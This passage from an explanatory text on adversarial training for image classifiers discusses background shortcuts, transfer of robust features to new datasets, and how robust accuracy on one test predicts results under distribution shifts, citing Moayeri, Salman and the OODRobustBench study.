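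An attack with an ℓ₂ budget of ε can change the model's output by up to ε times the Euclidean length of its weight vector. This is ε if the model uses only the animal, but about 0.71ε if it uses both features, so adversarial training favours using the background too. With an ℓ∞ budget, the maximum change is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is ε in both cases, so using the background helps only if its values vary on a larger scale than the animal's. If they are three times as large, the model can produce the same output from the background alone with a weight of one third, which reduces the attack's effect to ε/3.

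Moayeri and colleagues tested the prediction on 20 ResNets adversarially trained on ImageNet, ten with each kind of budget. Because these networks are less accurate on ImageNet than ordinary ones, the researchers divided each network's accuracy on shifted images by its accuracy on ImageNet. This ratio was about the same as for ordinary networks on images with noise, blur and other damage, but lower on ObjectNet.

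ObjectNet changes more than backgrounds, so that result doesn't show which change was responsible. In a more direct test, researchers pasted objects onto backgrounds taken either from pictures of the same class or from random pictures. Nine of the ten ℓ₂-trained networks lost more accuracy on random backgrounds than ordinary networks did, but only five of the ten ℓ∞-trained networks did. One ℓ₂-trained ResNet-50 lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

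Shortcuts can also raise measured robustness. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 images red or green so that the tint helped to predict the class. The more reliable the tint was, the more accurate the networks were under adversarial attack, as long as the test images had the same relation between tint and class. High robust accuracy can therefore come partly from a feature that would not predict the class in another setting.

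The effect of adversarial training depends on the data and the shift. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025), for instance, reports a benefit for sound recordings.

Training for natural shifts gives little protection against adversarial attacks. Zou and Liu attacked networks trained with several such methods on five image datasets. Under an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD), one of these methods, a version of risk extrapolation (REx), averaged 1.4% accuracy, the same as with ordinary training. Two methods that Zou and Liu designed for both natural shifts and attacks averaged more than 53%.

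### Robust features on new tasks

Adversarial training can produce useful features even when it makes the original classifier less accurate. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) adapted ImageNet networks to 12 other image datasets, either by training only a new last layer or by retraining the whole network. The table gives the accuracy on some of these datasets and the average over all 12.

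| Dataset | Ordinary, new last layer | Robust, new last layer | Ordinary, whole network | Robust, whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1% | 81.2% | 86.2% | 89.2% |
| Aircraft | 38.5% | 44.2% | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| Flowers | 91.8% | 92.1% | 97.1% | 96.9% |
| Average of 12 | 68.5% | 73.6% | 86.6% | 87.3% |

Much of the average gain with a new last layer came from the two CIFAR datasets, and only a small advantage remained when the whole network was retrained.

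Salman and colleagues found that the best ℓ₂ attack budget was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but roughly ten times smaller for most of the other datasets. They suspect that the best budget depends on how much fine detail a task requires. CIFAR images have only 32 × 32 pixels, so even after enlargement they contain little fine detail for a robust network to miss. When the researchers shrank the images in all the datasets to this size before enlarging them, the effect of the budget became much more similar across datasets.

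Robustness and ordinary accuracy each seem to help performance on other datasets. Among networks trained with the same perturbation budget of 3, those with higher ImageNet accuracy also did better on CIFAR-10 (R² = 0.97).

Like Kirichenko and colleagues' results with retrained last layers, these results are evidence about a network's features, not about how the original classifier generalizes. Features that work better for new tasks can still favour backgrounds. When Moayeri and colleagues trained new last layers for Waterbirds, all ten ℓ₂-trained networks and six of the ten ℓ∞-trained networks lost more accuracy on unexpected backgrounds than ordinary networks did.

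### When one test predicts another

A model's results on one test can predict its failure on another if both depend on the same weakness and the shift makes that weakness matter more often. Examples of such weaknesses are difficulty with small gaps between values in sorting, and a decision boundary close to the inputs, which leaves a classifier vulnerable to both random noise and small attacks. To predict failure under a new shift, researchers need to know which inputs cause the failure and how common those inputs will become. Without that knowledge, they can rely on a robustness guarantee only if it covers the shift.

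Predicting which of several networks will do best only requires that the networks fail in similar ways. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) attacked 706 robust networks on familiar images and on images with natural shifts or damage. Under many of these shifts, robust accuracy on familiar images predicted robust accuracy on shifted images almost linearly. Robust accuracy still fell by an average of 18 points for CIFAR-10 networks and 27 points for ImageNet networks, both under attacks with ℓ∞ budgets.

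Some networks were far from the general pattern. Robust accuracy fell by 46 points for one training method when the researchers added random noise to the images, compared with an average fall of 9. Robustness to ℓ∞ and ℓ₂ attacks also poorly predicted robustness to other kinds of attack, such as changes of colour or slight distortions of shape.

The CIFAR-10 network with the highest robust accuracy on the familiar test scored 70.7% there but averaged 35.8% under six kinds of unfamiliar attack. Another network scored 53.8% on the familiar test and 46.2% under the unfamiliar attacks. It ranked 70th on the familiar test but 3rd when Li and colleagues averaged each network's results for shifted images and unfamiliar attacks.
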